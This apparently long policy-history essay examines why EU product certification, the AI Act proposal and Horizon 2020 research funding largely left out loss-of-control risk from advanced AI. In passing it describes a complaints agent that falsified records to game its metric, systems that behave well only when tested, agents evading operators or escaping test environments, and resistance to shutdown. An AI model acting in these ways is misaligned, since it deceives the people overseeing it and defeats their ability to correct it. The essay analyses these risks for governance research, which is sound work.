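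## Did product safety and certification leave these risks out?

Product safety and certification did largely leave these risks out. EU product law starts from the purpose a maker declares for a product, and no such declaration covers the danger of an AI system working around its operators. Certification engineers also need a defined task and a failure rate they can estimate, and they had neither for superintelligence. But European nuclear and aviation engineers had dealt for decades with disasters too rare to count, so AI researchers could have borrowed their methods. This explanation is an inference, because certification researchers described what their methods require but seldom gave those requirements as a reason for not studying superintelligence.

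### From intended purpose to CE mark

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products by setting general safety goals in law and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. BSI's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules*, from the British standards organisation, lists the elements, from essential requirements to market surveillance. Suppose a company makes an app for a wristwatch:

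1. The company declares an intended purpose. If the app only counts steps, it isn't a medical device. If the company claims that it detects dangerous heart rhythms, it is.
2. The purpose determines the risk class, and a higher class brings stricter checks.
3. The company builds the app to technical standards. If these are the official European ones, authorities presume that the app meets the legal requirements those standards cover.
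4. The company carries out the conformity assessment. For low-risk products it can do this alone. For riskier ones it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the job.
5. The company signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and can then sell the app anywhere in the EU.
6. After the sale, the company monitors how the app performs and reports serious incidents. National inspectors can order it off the market.

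A product that changes enough counts as new. Whoever changed it must then prepare the documentation, sign the declaration and apply the CE mark, as an original manufacturer would, according to *2022 Blue Guide*, the law firm CMS's account of the European Commission's guidance on product rules. The guidance isn't binding, but it covers goods as different as toys, radio equipment and fertilisers, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide*.

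Product safety and certification assume that someone who knows what a product is for can work out how it might hurt people, which is true of a toaster.

### The April 2021 proposal

The Commission applied the same sequence to AI. Its proposal classified systems as high-risk based on their purpose rather than their design, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explained. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check, such as certain machines, or because its use was on a list that included recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed almost no new duties on most AI systems.

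The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs and technical documents, inform users, allow human supervision, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In most cases the provider would assess its own system, but Taylor Wessing noted that biometric identification systems would need a notified body. The provider would then register the system in an EU database and apply the CE mark.

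The European Commission chose product law because of the proposal's legal basis. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* bases the proposal mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows common rules for the internal market. The Commission feared that different national laws on AI would split that market, and it wanted to impose only the minimum requirements needed. For machinery, medical devices and toys, assessors would check the AI requirements as part of their existing procedures. The proposal would not apply directly to aviation or cars, which have their own approval systems, but lawmakers would have to take the requirements into account when they next wrote detailed rules for those sectors.

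Some parts of the proposal came close to addressing loss of control. It listed a "stop" button as a possible means of human oversight, but an assessor would only have to check that the button worked in normal use, not against a system with a reason to disable it. The proposal also covered systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that affected compliance would require a new assessment unless the provider had planned and assessed them in advance. This would have helped against the drift in values that the HLEG described in its 2018 draft, if someone noticed the change.

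The definition of AI left little room for the loss-of-control argument, which concerns systems that pursue goals other than the ones people set. The recitals reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* describe an AI system as producing its outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

### A model with no declared purpose

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could summarise, translate, answer questions and write simple computer code. Under the Commission's proposal, the same model would have almost no duties attached to it in a spell-checker but would be high-risk in a program that ranks job applicants. On its own it had no risk class, because its maker had not declared a use to check against the proposal's list.

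The first attempt to deal with this came from Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, was a compromise text for national officials to discuss the next day, so it wasn't yet an agreed position. Its new Article 52a covered general-purpose AI systems, described in an accompanying recital as able to perform generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. Under the draft, these systems had no intended purpose within the meaning of the law, so selling or using one would not, by itself, trigger any duties.

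The duties would fall on whoever gave the system a purpose that the law covered. For example, if a ten-person firm in Lyon built an American language model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the firm would become the provider and be responsible for the whole tool's compliance. Under the recital, the model's maker should also cooperate "as appropriate".

The rule had a reasonable basis. A steelmaker doesn't certify every crane built from its steel, and the crane-builder knows far more about the loads. But the firm in Lyon would know very little about the model it was using. It hadn't seen the training data and couldn't retrain the model. It would also have no reason to test anything except the ranking of applicants, so no one would be responsible for assessing dangers that came from the model's general abilities.

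EU law already had another way to regulate materials. Under the REACH regulation of 2006, companies that make or import at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply information on its uses and hazardous properties. A similar rule for AI could have required developers to report their largest models' capabilities. The final AI Act did add duties for makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk.

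The drafters also exempted research. Under the Council of the European Union's text, the law would not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research activity that didn't put a system on the market or into service. Yet a developer could lose control of a system long before selling it. A law about selling products can sensibly leave laboratories to other laws, but no other EU law covered the possibility that an experimental AI agent might escape from a laboratory.

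### What certifiers need

A pedestrian detector for a car is a good example of something that certifiers can assess, at least in part. They begin with a specification, which states what correct behaviour is. One common specification requires that small disturbances in a picture never change the result. If f is the detector, x a picture and ε the largest disturbance allowed, then

f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

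Testing can only check a sample of the pictures x′, while verification researchers try to prove the statement for all of them at once. In 2018, a group at ETH Zurich published an early method for doing this with neural networks. Researchers have also proposed formal definitions of a system that accepts correction, but an assessor could not check any of them in a large neural network.

Certifiers also need to know where a system begins and ends, and where people will use it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) counts the software that checks a pedestrian detector's output as part of the system under assessment, but not the software that plans the car's route. In December 2021 German authorities approved a Mercedes system that drives by itself, but only on suitable motorways at up to 60 km/h. An AI agent with internet access has no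 such boundary, because its surroundings include every computer it can reach.

Certification tests must be repeatable, and behaviour in them must indicate behaviour in use. A pedestrian detector doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. But a system that recognises tests, and can better achieve its own goal by passing them, could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. More tests of the same kind would then add no evidence about how it behaves in use.

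Finally, certifiers want to estimate how often the system fails. They can count the pedestrians the detector misses, but in 2021 they had no serious cases to count of AI systems escaping human control.

### One scheme and what it tests

The "AI Assessment Catalog", by Poretschkin and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems and the University of Bonn, is one of the most detailed European schemes. It appeared in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. It adapts its six dimensions from the HLEG's requirements and divides them into 19 risk areas.

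| Dimension | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Discrimination that the system learns during development or that appears later |
| Autonomy and control | Whether people and the system share tasks appropriately; whether users and affected people know enough to intervene |
| Transparency | Whether users, affected people and experts can understand the results; whether the records allow an audit |
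| Reliability | Errors on normal data, on disturbed or manipulated data, and on data the system was never meant to handle; whether it estimates its own uncertainty realistically |
| Safety and security | Injury or damage after a malfunction; manipulation and loss of service |
| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets |

In five of the six dimensions, the assessor also checks for changes over time, such as new user behaviour or a model that keeps learning.

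The assessor first rates how much damage a failure in each dimension could do, as low, medium or high, and may skip any dimension rated low. Reliability can never be rated low, because a program that gave random answers would then do just as well. For the remaining dimensions, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives and chooses criteria, measurable ones where possible. Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate this with automatic translation, where a common score measures from 0 to 100 how closely the result matches a human translation. Germany's roadmap for AI standards recommends at least 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. The assessor then examines the measures the developer has taken and writes an argument that the objectives have been met.

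An assessor could use the autonomy dimension to object that an AI agent has too much freedom. Poretschkin and colleagues also tell assessors to look for risks beyond those listed. But they leave out the interaction of several AI components. They also leave out safety risks that exist even when the system works without error, because they don't regard these as specific to AI. The complaints agent described earlier, which falsified records to keep its number of open complaints low, might not be malfunctioning if judged by that number, which it was built to improve.

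That boundary made sense for a practical guide in 2021, when a typical system sorted applications or inspected car bodies. It also let a careful engineer work through all 19 risk areas without having to ask whether a system might resist correction.

### Probability times severity

Engineers commonly define risk by the same multiplication that expected-value reasoning uses:

risk = probability × severity.

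The following example is invented. A benefits office uses an AI system that wrongly refuses 10,000 claims a year, costing each claimant €2,000 on average. The loss is practically certain, so the risk is 1 × €20 million = €20 million a year. In the same country, an AI agent that helps run the power grid might one day evade its operators and cause a blackout costing €50 billion. Experts put the chance of this between one in a million and one in a hundred per year.

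| Yearly probability of the blackout | Expected loss per year | Compared with the wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €50,000 | 400 times smaller |
| 1 in 10,000 | €5 million | 4 times smaller |
| 1 in 2,500 | €20 million | Equal |
| 1 in 200 | €250 million | 12.5 times larger |
| 1 in 100 | €500 million | 25 times larger |

The ranking changes at a probability of one in 2,500, which is well inside the experts' range. Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the ranking, because there are two plausible midpoints. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is about one in 200, which makes the blackout the larger risk, but their geometric mean is one in 10,000, which makes it the smaller one.

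The operators couldn't settle the question by observation in time either. To be 95 per cent confident that the probability is below one in 2,500, they would need about 7,500 years without a blackout. They could instead pool ten years of records from 750 similar grids, but only if the agents stayed equally capable throughout, and developers would replace them long before the decade ended.

Someone who relies on this formula will tend to work on the mistaken refusals, because both numbers are available for them. One number is missing for the blackout, but that is no evidence that the blackout is the smaller risk.

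### How nuclear and aviation engineers handle rare disasters

Aircraft makers can't measure how often their rarest disasters happen either. Demonstrating the one-in-a-billion standard by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of flying. Instead they combine the known failure rates of parts with rules about design. For software, they follow a standard published jointly by the European body EUROCAE and an American one. It sets how strictly developers must work according to the severity of a possible failure, whatever its probability, and doesn't use a failure rate.

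Safety engineers also use redundancy. If a safety system has two channels and each fails once in 1,000 demands, both should fail together once in a million, provided their failures are independent. If just 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail together about once in 20,000 demands, which is 50 times as often. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out almost all the emergency generators. Airbus reduces the danger of a shared fault by using different types of flight-control computer, with different software, in the same aircraft. For AI, this suggests that a second copy of a model would be a poor check on the first, because it would share the same faults.

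Containment limits the damage when prevention fails. In 1979, about half the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The equivalent for an AI agent is a closed test environment with few permissions and no internet connection.

A safety case brings such measures together in a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough to operate. The operator has to convince a regulator. British nuclear regulators have long relied on safety cases, and since the 1990s EU law has required similar reports from the operators of the most dangerous chemical plants. The argument can rest on containment or on a lack of dangerous capability, so the operator doesn't always need to estimate the overall probability of disaster.

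These methods have an important limit when applied to AI. Engineers who estimate how often a barrier fails normally assume that failures are accidental. That assumption suits a reactor, which obeys well-understood physics and does not search for a way out, but a capable agent might try thousands of routes and use the one that works. The agents that left OpenAI's test environments in 2026 show that this difficulty is real. The methods would still have given researchers in 2019 useful work, such as deciding what evidence a laboratory should need before running a more capable system.

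### Why researchers borrowed the certificate

Supporters of certification openly described its commercial advantages. Poretschkin and colleagues wrote that assessments could help with branding and competition, and that a scheme had to fit existing audits to be practical and marketable. In a foreword, Andreas Pinkwart, a former economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, promoted the catalogue as a benchmark for trustworthy AI "made in Germany". Certification also had institutional support. Fraunhofer works with Germany's information-security office and its standards institute on the project behind the catalogue, according to Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI*.

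The other likely reasons are inferences. The Commission's proposal was likely to create a market for conformity assessments. It was modelled on the rules for machines, medical devices and toys. It left aviation, where engineers had the most experience with rare catastrophes, largely to aviation regulators. A safety case also needs an operator with a dangerous installation and a regulator who can refuse permission to run it. Europe had no such regulator for AI, and American companies were building most of the largest models. European researchers who wanted their methods used could, however, find many firms with products to certify.

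The separation was never complete. The written argument at the end of a Fraunhofer assessment closely resembles a small safety case. Engineers in Toulouse were already trying to bring machine learning into aviation's safety procedures, although the EU aviation safety agency's first guidance on the subject, published in 2021, covered only low levels of automation.

Certification work also continued after the debate changed. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, Fraunhofer's *Designing Trustworthy and Transparent AI Systems Using Assessment Tools* (2023) promoted the institute's assessment tools for the Hannover trade fair and argued that the excitement over ChatGPT made quality and control more important. Austrian companies can now apply for a seal of quality under Know Center's *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026), which adds digital sovereignty to the familiar principles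 of trustworthy AI.

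## Did funding and institutions steer researchers elsewhere?

Public funding probably helped keep European researchers on trustworthy AI, but it is a weaker explanation of why they first set superintelligence and loss of control aside. In a €50 million call for research networks, the Commission asked for AI that was explainable, unbiased, safe and useful to industry, and mentioned neither AGI nor loss of control. But researchers could get money elsewhere, and some had helped shape the agenda that the Commission funded. The money's influence on their choices has to be inferred, because researchers rarely say in print that they picked a topic to suit a funder.

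### How a call shapes research

In a topic call, the Commission describes the work it wants and the impacts it expects, and groups of universities and companies compete for the money. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, independent experts normally scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, impact and implementation. A proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total. The experts assessed excellence only to the extent that the proposed work matched the topic, and they judged impact against the impacts listed in the call.

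Suppose a group had proposed to study whether AI agents would resist being switched off. The experts might have given it 4.5 for excellence and 4 for implementation, but only 2.5 for impact because the results would do little for European industry. The total of 11 would have been high enough, but the proposal would have failed because its impact score was too low. A group that expected this would have dropped the idea or rewritten it as a robustness problem.

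The winners then hire doctoral students, who write theses on the funded subject and use that work to apply for their next jobs. Changing direction later is difficult. The American economist Kyle Myers (2020) studied how medical researchers responded to targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health, and found that moving a scientist even slightly away from her usual topics took a substantial amount of money. If AI researchers behave similarly, calls for trustworthy AI mostly attracted people who already worked on something close to it, and a small grant for research on superintelligence would have moved few of them.

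### The call for excellence networks

The call appears in *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. The Commission wanted up to four networks, at up to €12 million each, plus €2 million for coordination. It expected the networks to strengthen European research, attract talent and contribute to trustworthy AI, "the trademark for AI 'made in Europe'".

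Companies were involved at every stage. Industrial research teams would help define each network's priorities, and the scientific challenges had to have "industrial relevance". The networks would demonstrate progress through use cases and run doctoral programmes focused on industrial problems. The Commission hoped to turn these programmes into a world-recognised brand.

Applicants could choose among four technical areas: the foundations of AI together with trusted AI; robots; perception and interaction with people; and AI that runs on local devices. Under trusted AI, CORDIS lists explainable and unbiased AI, safety, reliability and verifiability, followed by "etc." The call therefore didn't exclude research on loss of control. An applicant could have presented it as safety research, but would still have had to explain what a company could do with the results.

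The Commission chose four winners in March 2020: TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, AI4Media for the media, and ELISE for machine learning. More than 130 universities and other organisations applied to join TAILOR, and 55 became partners, according to Linköping University (2020). The University of Bologna puts the EU's contribution at €12 million for a planned three years, and lists Volkswagen and Philips among the partners. The money came from the "Industrial Leadership" part of Horizon 2020, according to CORDIS's *AI systems made safe, transparent and reliable*.

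Shared equally, TAILOR's €12 million budget would have given each partner about €218,000, roughly the cost of one junior researcher for three years. That is too little to explain a large laboratory's choice of research topics. But TAILOR was one project among many. In 2018 the Commission planned to spend €1.5 billion on AI by the end of 2020, more than a hundred times TAILOR's budget.

### Did loss of control appear in TAILOR?

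About 18 months into the TAILOR project, its researchers described their plans in a draft of the *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*. The draft does not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence", but it mentions loss of control.

| Work package | Subject | Closest point to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Explainability, safety and robustness, fairness, accountability, privacy, sustainability | Traditional safety engineering is inadequate for systems that act more autonomously and keep adapting |
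| 4 | Combining machine learning with logic and optimisation | Models that people can understand more easily |
| 5 | How AI agents decide and learn how to act | An agent that decides for itself might get out of control |
| 6 | Agents that work with people and with each other | Agents should explain their motives and intended actions |
| 7 | Automating the design of AI systems | A supervising program calls in an expert when it can't keep a system safe |
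| 8 | Links with industry and the public sector | People should be able to intervene at any time |

In work package 5, the researchers wrote that letting an agent deliberate about its own behaviour "carries significant risks of the agent getting out-of-control". They wanted human specifications to guide such agents, people to oversee them, and mathematical methods to verify that they behave safely.

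This addressed part of the problem. Verification can show that an agent obeys its specification, which would catch many accidents, but not that the specification is what people meant. The agent that closed customer complaints without solving them would pass if its specification mentioned only the number of open complaints. The researchers also recommended agents that recognise when a decision is ethically questionable and ask for supervision. That works only if the agent asks, so it helps little against an agent that scores better on its own measure by avoiding its supervisors.

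The passage still counts against a simple funding explanation. Researchers paid by an industry-oriented grant discussed agents that escape control in a document for the Commission. They also cited a paper on the unwanted side effects of AI agents co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Cambridge existential-risk centre. They could address the subject, but it remained a small part of the programme.

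The roadmap is mostly about other topics. Its section on foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, deals mainly with bias, neglected languages, energy use and dependence on American companies. About 180 people from research, industry and politics attended workshops on the public sector, transport and health, and TAILOR used their concerns to set research priorities. People who work in these fields will naturally ask for help with the problems they face there.

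Europe also had less of the expertise and equipment that experiments on loss of control would require. TAILOR's researchers noted that, apart from DeepMind in London, Europe was weak in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They also noted that a single European university usually couldn't afford to train a large language model. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview for the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger complained that companies were hiring computer scientists before they had finished their doctorates, and that universities would have to pay at least four times a professor's salary to get them back. These shortages held back experiments more than theory, since Omohundro and Bostrom had made the loss-of-control argument without needing large models.

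### Did the money lead or follow?

A funding call can resemble the research it pays for because researchers adapted to the call, or because they had already persuaded officials to fund their existing work. CLAIRE had declared its interest in human-centred AI before the Commission published the call for networks. According to Linköping University, CLAIRE members then initiated three of the four winning networks. CLAIRE's leader, Holger Hoos, coordinated the separate project that connected all four. Fredrik Heintz, who coordinated TAILOR, also sat on the HLEG, so he had helped to define trustworthy AI before he received money to study it. This overlap is not improper, since officials need advice from people who know the field, but it makes it hard to tell how far funding steered the research.

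The researchers also intended to influence later funding. Linköping University (2022) presented the roadmap as guidance for research funders and decision-makers, and it was to cover 2022 to 2030, according to CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*. In its 2022 call for further networks, also published by CORDIS, the Commission asked for accuracy, robustness, verifiability and performance guarantees. Officials and researchers were using the same vocabulary by then, and anyone who wanted to work on superintelligence would have had to convince both groups.

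But European scholars could also work outside topic calls. The European Research Council (ERC), which had about €13 billion under Horizon 2020, lets applicants choose their own subjects and judges proposals on scientific excellence. Its grants for established researchers could reach €2.5 million, more than ten times the average TAILOR partner's share. National funders also accept proposals on any topic, and professors with permanent posts can write philosophy or mathematics without a grant. If calls had been the only obstacle, more work on superintelligence should have appeared through these routes. Its scarcity suggests that many researchers weren't interested, or that they expected the colleagues judging their proposals to lack interest.

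### Trust as Europe's selling point

The trustworthy-AI label was also part of an economic strategy, as Metzinger explained in Forschung & Lehre. He said Europe had already lost to the United States and China in parts of the technology race, though nobody wanted to admit it. But if buyers couldn't trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, he reasoned, trustworthiness could become Europe's unique selling point.

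Metzinger has both praised and scorned this strategy. He told the magazine that the basic European idea was exactly right, but that the large companies didn't mean it and treated ethical standards as marketing. A year earlier, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna and another HLEG member, had urged the Commission to combine trustworthy AI with its climate policy. They predicted in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the world would soon want to buy the result. In 2019, in the extracts from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he had called the whole story of trustworthy AI a way to develop future markets and said that ethics debates served as decoration for an investment strategy.

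Such a strategy favours problems that customers can recognise. A hospital can ask whether a diagnostic program explains its results or protects patient data, and may pay more for one that does. In 2019 no customer was asking whether the program would resist being switched off. The strategy also assumed that Americans and Chinese would lead in the most capable AI, so Europeans may have found it easy to regard loss of control as a problem for American and Chinese laboratories. But Europe could also have tried to sell AI systems that reliably accept correction, since they are more trustworthy than systems that don't.

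### Industry and "ethics washing"

Critics of the HLEG often point to its membership. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM among its 52 members, or 26 including lobby groups, but only four experts in ethics. Loi and colleagues counted 24 business representatives, so the totals depend a little on how members are classified. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was a member, thought industry had too much weight. She counted three voices for the software company SAP: an employee, its lobby association, and the HLEG's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

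However, counting people by affiliation is a poor guide to their opinions about superintelligence. For example, the Commission listed Jaan Tallinn under his investment company, although he had co-founded the existential-risk centre in Cambridge.

Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they debate ethics to delay or prevent binding law. According to Klöver and Fanta, he thought politicians sometimes did the same. The charge fits the deletion of the "red lines" well, since a list of forbidden uses could have led to product bans. Pachl also said that industry members played down AI's risks in the discussions. Any attempt to prevent legislation altogether failed, because the Commission proposed the AI Act two years later.

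The charge fits the passage on long-term risks much less well. The passage called for research and for keeping the risks in view, which would have placed almost no burden on Nokia or SAP. If the distraction claim is right, a company that wanted to postpone regulation should have welcomed the passage. The two suspicions imply opposite behaviour, so critics can't use both to explain the same deletion without evidence of what the companies wanted.

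The reported opponents, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, were academics. Klöver and Fanta mention that Floridi had recently wanted to advise Google on its ethics board, but they report no comparable tie for Dignum. They give no evidence that the Google role affected Floridi's position, and he had already published his doubts about superintelligence in 2016. Business members, who made up half the group, may have been glad to see the passage go and could certainly have made it harder to keep. But on the available evidence, the academics' disbelief in superintelligence explains the deletion better than industry pressure does.

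The lack of permanent posts also mattered. The HLEG proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, about one for every major European university, and Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission ignored the idea. The Commission had also published its 2020 white paper without waiting for the group's final results, and the two concluded that the ethicists had been a "fig leaf". Permanent posts would have made hundreds of people less dependent on the next funding call, but the chairs were to cover AI ethics generally, so many holders would no doubt have studied bias and privacy anyway.

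### The private money behind AI safety

Research on catastrophic risks from AI depended heavily on a few private donors. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute distributed about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, among 37 projects. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the later work and published its grants. Three of the larger ones appear below, with TAILOR for comparison.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Planned period |
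|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6 million | 5 years |
| OpenAI, then a non-profit | 2017 | $30 million | 3 years |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2018 | Up to £13.4 million | 3 years |
| TAILOR, 55 partners | 2020 | €12 million | 3 years |

The Oxford grant, worth about €15 million at the time, was larger than TAILOR's entire EU budget and went to one institute, although much of it depended on successful hiring. The OpenAI grant was general support, so not all of it paid for safety research. Even so, this funding was much more concentrated than TAILOR's. A young philosopher who wanted to work on superintelligence could apply to an Oxford institute dedicated to such questions, while Paris and Berlin had no public institute of that kind.

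Some Europeans conclude that funding created the debate about existential risk. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, the FDP, argues in *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the debate did not arise organically. It attributes the debate to a network around effective altruism, and names Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried as billionaires who put hundreds of millions of dollars into it. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. The foundation wants more openness about who pays for such research and who advises politicians.

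The demand for openness is reasonable, and the donors clearly enlarged the field, but they did not invent it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could design better machines and would need to be docile enough to remain under control. Omohundro's paper and Bostrom's book also came before the largest grants, though Bostrom's institute had relied on private donors since it began in 2005.

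Public money also shapes what researchers study. The Commission paid for four networks, and thousands of pages on trustworthy AI followed. A proposal on superintelligence would probably have done badly under "Industrial Leadership", as would a proposal to audit a welfare algorithm with a donor who wanted to prevent human extinction. Elected governments approve the public budget, and anyone can read the criteria for awarding it. Private donors can support an unpopular idea sooner, but their choices depend on very few people's judgment. The source of the money doesn't show whether the research is right in either case, and hardly anyone doubts that algorithmic discrimination is real just because the Commission funded work on trustworthy AI.

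### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to compare rejected and funded European proposals on AI risk. CORDIS lists funded projects, but the Commission keeps rejected proposals confidential. Without those proposals, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers turned down work on loss of control or rarely saw any.

A useful study would need every proposal from several calls, with the experts' scores on each criterion. Researchers who didn't know the outcomes would sort the proposals by subject, then compare success rates between applicants with similar records. If proposals on loss-of-control risk scored high for excellence but low for impact, that would suggest that the wording of the calls put them at a disadvantage, while low scores for excellence would suggest that reviewers doubted the science.

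Whether a low number of awards suggests that reviewers treated loss-of-control proposals unequally would depend heavily on how many were submitted. Suppose that 12 per cent of comparable proposals on present harms won funding. If applicants had submitted 60 proposals on loss of control and reviewers had treated them equally, about seven should have won, and two or fewer would win by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. With ten proposals, none would win 28 per cent of the time, so a lack of awards would not show unequal treatment.

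Even complete records would not show who decided against applying. Comparing proposals for topic calls with proposals to the ERC, where applicants choose the subject, could help show whether the calls deterred them. If loss of control was much more common among ERC proposals, the topic calls were probably discouraging it. If it was equally rare in both, the likelier cause would be researchers' own interests or their expectations about what any panel would accept. Interviews with people who had considered the subject and dropped it could help distinguish these two causes.

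## Which European researchers changed their position after 2023?

After 2023, there is clearer evidence of new people studying loss of control than of anyone changing their mind. Häggström had worried about it for years, and Floridi kept the view of AI on which he had based his doubts. Thilo Hagendorff, a German ethicist who once compared ethics guidelines, began testing whether language models can deceive people. Younger researchers, some of whom had worked on robustness, started safety groups in Tübingen. In October 2026, several hundred scientists, some of them European, agreed on the narrower point that AI systems that can break into computers should start out disconnected from the internet.

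### Two appeals and their European signatories

In the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, the signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They gave their reasons as questions about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation.

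Häggström signed the letter, as did Carles Sierra, a Spanish computer scientist who led the European Association for Artificial Intelligence, and Raja Chatila, a roboticist in Paris who had sat on the HLEG. Chatila's signature may reflect a change of position, since he had helped write Guidelines that confined AGI to a footnote, but two of the letter's four questions concern propaganda and jobs, and he could have signed because of those alone.

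People who signed the extinction-risk statement are less likely to have had other motives. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May and confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). This check was sensible because the pause letter had at first carried some forged names, including that of Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who was then Meta's chief AI scientist.

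In the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center also wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts were worried. If European researchers had avoided the subject because they expected their colleagues to disapprove, a list of respected names could make it easier for them to raise it, even without a new argument.

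But the signatories that the press picked out did not work at universities in the EU. TNW's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction,’ warn European tech luminaries* (2023) described a sizeable proportion of the signatories as European and named three: Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind in London; Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia; and Geoffrey Hinton, a British scientist who had worked in Toronto for decades. Hinton is the best-known researcher to change position in 2023. He told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did.

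### How would extinction happen?

Nello Cristianini, an Italian professor of AI at the University of Bath, replied the same week. In *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, Freethink's reprint of his article, he wrote that he had met many of the signatories and considered them solid scientists who meant well, but he objected that they had described no tangible way AI could kill every human being. Of the eight kinds of risk listed on the Center's website, he thought only the use of AI for weapons could plausibly lead to extinction, and even there the main example was chemical weapons, which a treaty already bans. He argued that without an account of how extinction could happen, readers are left alarmed and with nothing to do about it.

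The Center's list covered more than Cristianini acknowledged. It included systems that exploit a badly chosen measure of success, develop goals nobody intended, deceive their overseers and seek power, which are the main parts of the loss-of-control argument. The Center had also pointed readers to an account by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning. In DW's summary of that account, a superintelligent system might do great harm because a malicious person told it to, or because someone specified its goal badly. The list and Bengio's account help explain why a system might work against people, but they explain much less about how it would go on to kill eight billion of them. Cristianini was right that this last part of the story was missing.

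It's less clear how much follows from that. Any detailed scenario is less likely than the general outcome it illustrates, because every added detail is another thing that has to happen. Suppose there were 50 independent routes to extinction, each with a chance of one in a thousand. Together they would give a chance of nearly 5 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). A critic could examine the routes one at a time, find each of them far-fetched, and badly underestimate the total. But this calculation holds only if the routes exist, which is what Cristianini wanted somebody to show. His demand is also practical, because engineers can guard only against specific dangers, such as an agent copying itself to another machine.

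Cristianini wrote in 2023 that he favoured reducing any such risk and was prepared to work on it. In 2025 he published *Sovrumano* ("Superhuman"), an Italian book on whether machines can go beyond human intelligence.

### Replies from Karlsruhe, Leuven and Hamburg

UMBAU, the journal of the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, published a much angrier reply to the pause letter. *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* calls the letter's central claim "nonsense" and describes ChatGPT as a text generator with no consciousness and no idea what it is doing. "Criti-hype" is the American historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that relies on the hype about a technology, repeating boasts about it as threats.

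The essay is partly about who gets credit for warning about AI. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other women had warned for years that AI concentrates power, reproduces discrimination and uses a great deal of energy. Gebru lost her job at Google, while newspapers praised Hinton for his courage when he left the same company. The signatories cited a paper by Gebru and Bender in support of a fear that neither woman shared. That grievance is fair, and would be even if loss of control turned out to be a serious danger. The point about consciousness is weaker, since a system can act on a bad goal without being conscious. The essayist doesn't believe in AGI, but concedes that concern for the long-term effects of technology doesn't sound unreasonable at first, and objects mainly that longtermists care more about a hypothetical future than about people whom technology hurts today.

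On 31 March 2023, Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who had coordinated the HLEG, published an open letter at KU Leuven in Belgium with Mieke De Ketelaere, Mark Coeckelbergh, Pierre Dewitte and Yves Poullet, titled *We are not ready for manipulative AI*. A few days earlier, the Belgian press had reported that a man had taken his own life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The letter argued that people form emotional bonds with software that imitates a person, even when they know what it is, and that this makes them easy to manipulate. It criticised the draft AI Act for treating most chatbots as low-risk. The Commission's proposal required providers to do little more than tell users that they were dealing with a machine, which would hardly help people who already knew that.

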